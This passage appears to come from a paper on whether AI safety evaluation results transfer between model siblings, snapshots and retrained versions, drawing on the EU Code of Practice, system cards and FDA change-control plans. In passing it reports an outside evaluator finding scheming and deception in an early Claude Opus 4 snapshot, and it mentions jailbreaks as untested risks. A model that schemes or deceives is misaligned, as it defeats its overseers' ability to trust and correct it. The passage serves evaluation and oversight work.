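With 200 questions, the lenient rule accepts most models that are clearly better, and the strict rule rejects most siblings. With 2,000, the two rules almost agree. The phrase "negligible margin of error" seems to fit the lenient rule and "sufficiently wide safety margin" the strict one, so a developer can satisfy both rules only with a large enough benchmark.

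A sibling that passes the benchmarks may still behave differently on inputs they don't test. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT differed on the swapped sentences, and Chang and colleagues' language models differed on jailbreaks. Benchmark scores for chemistry knowledge would not reveal such differences.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) argue that developers rely heavily on established benchmarks that weren't designed to measure the systemic risks in the new EU rules. They built a method for comparing 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and propensities that the rules list. The Code requires benchmarks to be relevant and at least state of the art, so a developer can't just use the most familiar ones. But equal scores support a claim of equal risk only to the extent that the questions cover that risk.

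Selection can also make the reference a poor guide, because Appendix 2 doesn't require the developer to report how many copies it trained before putting one forward.

A second sibling should therefore pass for risks that depend mainly on capability, provided the benchmarks are large enough. Its refusals and other safeguards need their own tests. The Code requires the developer to test whether safeguards work, including against jailbreaks, but the exemption removes the outside evaluators who might try attacks the developer didn't think of. Outside evaluators would be most useful for a sibling from a new pretraining run, because jailbreaks that failed against the first copy may work against the second.

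### Evidence that counts against a model

The Code also lets evidence about one model count against another. It defines a "similar model" as one that a developer assumes, based on the information available to it, has materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. The European Commission gives a serious incident or near miss with a similar model as an example of grounds for updating a safety report. The similar model may come from another company and have a different design, and the developer doesn't need benchmark scores to establish the similarity.

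METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, applies the same kind of reasoning to biological weapons. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each decided, as a precaution, that their model might have reached a dangerous level of capability. The template presumes that any model with similar scores on biological risk benchmarks has reached that level too, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much a model helps people, indicates otherwise.

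These models differ by design, so the transfer is less certain than between siblings. The three developers also made their original decisions as precautions, without having shown that their models were dangerous. Even so, a loose standard is reasonable here because a mistake leads to unnecessary safeguards. Stricter conditions are justified under Appendix 2, where a mistake could leave a dangerous model without external evaluation.

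### Earlier snapshots in system cards

Developers report their tests of a model at release in a system card. Testing takes weeks, and training often continues during that time, so some results come from earlier snapshots, or checkpoints. These checkpoints usually share the released model's pretraining run, which is a reason to expect similar behaviour. Chang and colleagues found close agreement between models from the same pretraining run, but this finding applies only partly, because their models received the same kind of post-training with different seeds, while a developer changes the post-training on purpose.

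OpenAI's system card for o3-mini, from January 2025, reports tests on both a near-final checkpoint and the released model. External red teaming, in which outside experts try to provoke harmful behaviour, and two persuasion tests with human participants used the near-final checkpoint. The other evaluations used the released model. This division is sensible because tests with people are slow to repeat. OpenAI said the released model had small post-training improvements on the same base model, and judged that the conclusions about risk from the checkpoint tests still applied. That judgement relies on the change having been small, but small changes in training don't always have small effects on behaviour.

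In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic argued against applying findings about an early snapshot to a later one. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found so much scheming and deception in the early snapshot that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic traced much of the problem to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions, and reported that later training had largely fixed it. The explanation is plausible, and a known fix is a better reason to expect a difference than an unexplained change. But a fix can introduce new faults, so the later snapshot still needed its own tests.

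OpenAI argued that reassuring results from a snapshot still applied to the released model, while Anthropic argued that alarming results no longer did, so both arguments favoured release. Either may well have been right. An assessor can check such an argument by repeating a sample of the tests on both the snapshot and the released model. If the two respond alike, the assessor has more reason to apply the remaining snapshot results to the released model.

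A more cautious method is to use the worst result from any snapshot. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, Anthropic tested six snapshots for dangerous capabilities, including early versions and versions without safety training, and considered all their scores in its final assessment. Using the worst result tends to overestimate capability. If six equally capable snapshots each took a 200-question test and truly knew 60% of the answers, the highest score would be about 4.4 points too high on average. But the released model may still exceed all the earlier ones if the last stage of training added a capability.

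The EU Code requires a developer to update its safety report if further post-training materially changes a model's capabilities or propensities. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the update before releasing the changed model. The report must also show how scores compare across model versions. A developer that uses snapshot results would therefore need to show the AI Office how much the snapshots and the released model differ.

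### Two checkpoints on one network range

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated network for practicing cyberattacks. The earlier checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. The checkpoints are two stages of one model, not siblings trained from different seeds.

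The success rate doubled, but the samples are small. If both checkpoints were equally capable, the probability of a split at least this uneven, given nine successes in 20 attempts overall, would be about 0.37 by Fisher's exact test, so these runs alone do not show a difference. Given the first result, the later checkpoint would have needed 9 successes in 10 to bring the probability below 0.05, because 8 gives 0.07.

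The runs don't show that the checkpoints are equal either. A 95% interval for the difference in their success rates extends from about 12 points in favour of the earlier checkpoint to 60 points in favour of the later one. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would have needed roughly 42 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Results from an early checkpoint are more useful for showing that a model has a dangerous ability than for showing that it lacks one. The earlier checkpoint's three successes show that it could complete the range, and it would be reasonable to presume that a later checkpoint could too, unless the extra training was meant to remove the ability. But if the earlier checkpoint had failed all ten attempts, its true success rate could still have been as high as about 26%, and further training could have raised it.

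### Approving a procedure for future versions

Medical device regulators approve some models before they exist. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. A December 2022 law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application.

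The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI devices recommends three parts for such a plan. The first describes the intended modifications. The second is a protocol for how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks. For example, the maker of a system that detects diabetic eye disease could plan to extend it to a new type of camera. The protocol would state how many images from that camera to collect, who will label them, and how accurate the retrained model must be on both the new and the old cameras. If a new version fails the tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version.

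The new versions have been trained further than the approved one, often on new data and possibly with a different seed. The FDA has no results for them when it approves the plan, so it relies on tests of the first version, the quality of the procedure and the manufacturer's promise to test each new version against fixed limits. Approval means the FDA considers this combination sufficient for that device and those changes. Only the later tests can show whether a particular update is as good as the original.

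US law also limits how far evidence can carry over from one device to another. Many devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version that the FDA originally authorised, not one modified later under the plan. This prevents the gradual drift that the EU Code's reference models might allow.

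The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Changes that the provider specified and documented at the first conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

### Testing each retrained version

If a company freezes a model and never replaces it, the relevant claim is about that model. If the company retrains every month, a certificate for the January model covers only one month of use. The regulator can either approve each month's model separately or approve a claim about the training process, namely that the versions it produces will meet the requirement. A regularly updated model is closer to Dietterich's email program than to his blood-cell classifier.

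Suppose the company behind the runway detector retrains it monthly, and the procedure has the same average and seed spread as before. Each untested version then has about a 7% chance of missing more than 1.5% of obstacles. If that figure is right, there is a 58% chance that at least one of twelve versions fails the requirement, even with good evidence about the process average.

Now suppose the approved procedure includes a test on 10,000 new images, and the company releases a version only if it misses at most 129. A version whose true miss rate is 1.5% would pass less than 5% of the time, and a worse version even less often. The chance of releasing at least one version that fails the requirement during the year falls below 4%. However, the test would also stop nearly one version in five, including many that meet the requirement. When it stops a version, the company could keep the previous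 one in service.

The claim about the process is sound here because the process includes the test. The spread across seeds shows how often the company will have to reject a version, and the test limits how many bad versions get through.

The company usually adds new images at each monthly retraining, so earlier versions differ from the next one in more than the seed. Their results can still show whether the procedure is stable. A miss rate of 1.9% on a version's test images would be three standard deviations above the old average, which would suggest that something in the data or code had changed. The company should then find the cause before it trains again, and the regulator should ask whether the approved plan still describes the process.

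Results from earlier versions can replace only a small part of the test on clear images and almost none of the test on foggy ones, where the copies differ more. A change control plan that requires a large test on clear images but none on foggy ones would therefore omit the test that earlier results can least replace. The equivalent for a language model would be to measure general knowledge after each update and assume that its refusals haven't changed.

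The test images also need replacing because the company learns something about them from each round of testing. Durand and colleagues' separate certification team would suit this arrangement, since monthly retraining already brings in new images.

A new version can also get worse in one place while improving overall. Suppose a retrained detector misses 0.9% of obstacles instead of 1.0%, but misses twice as many as before at one airport that supplies 2% of the images. With 10,000 images, only 200 come from that airport, and misses there might rise from two to four, which could easily be chance. The company needs either a larger sample from the airport or a gradual release in which it compares the new version's misses with the old version's.
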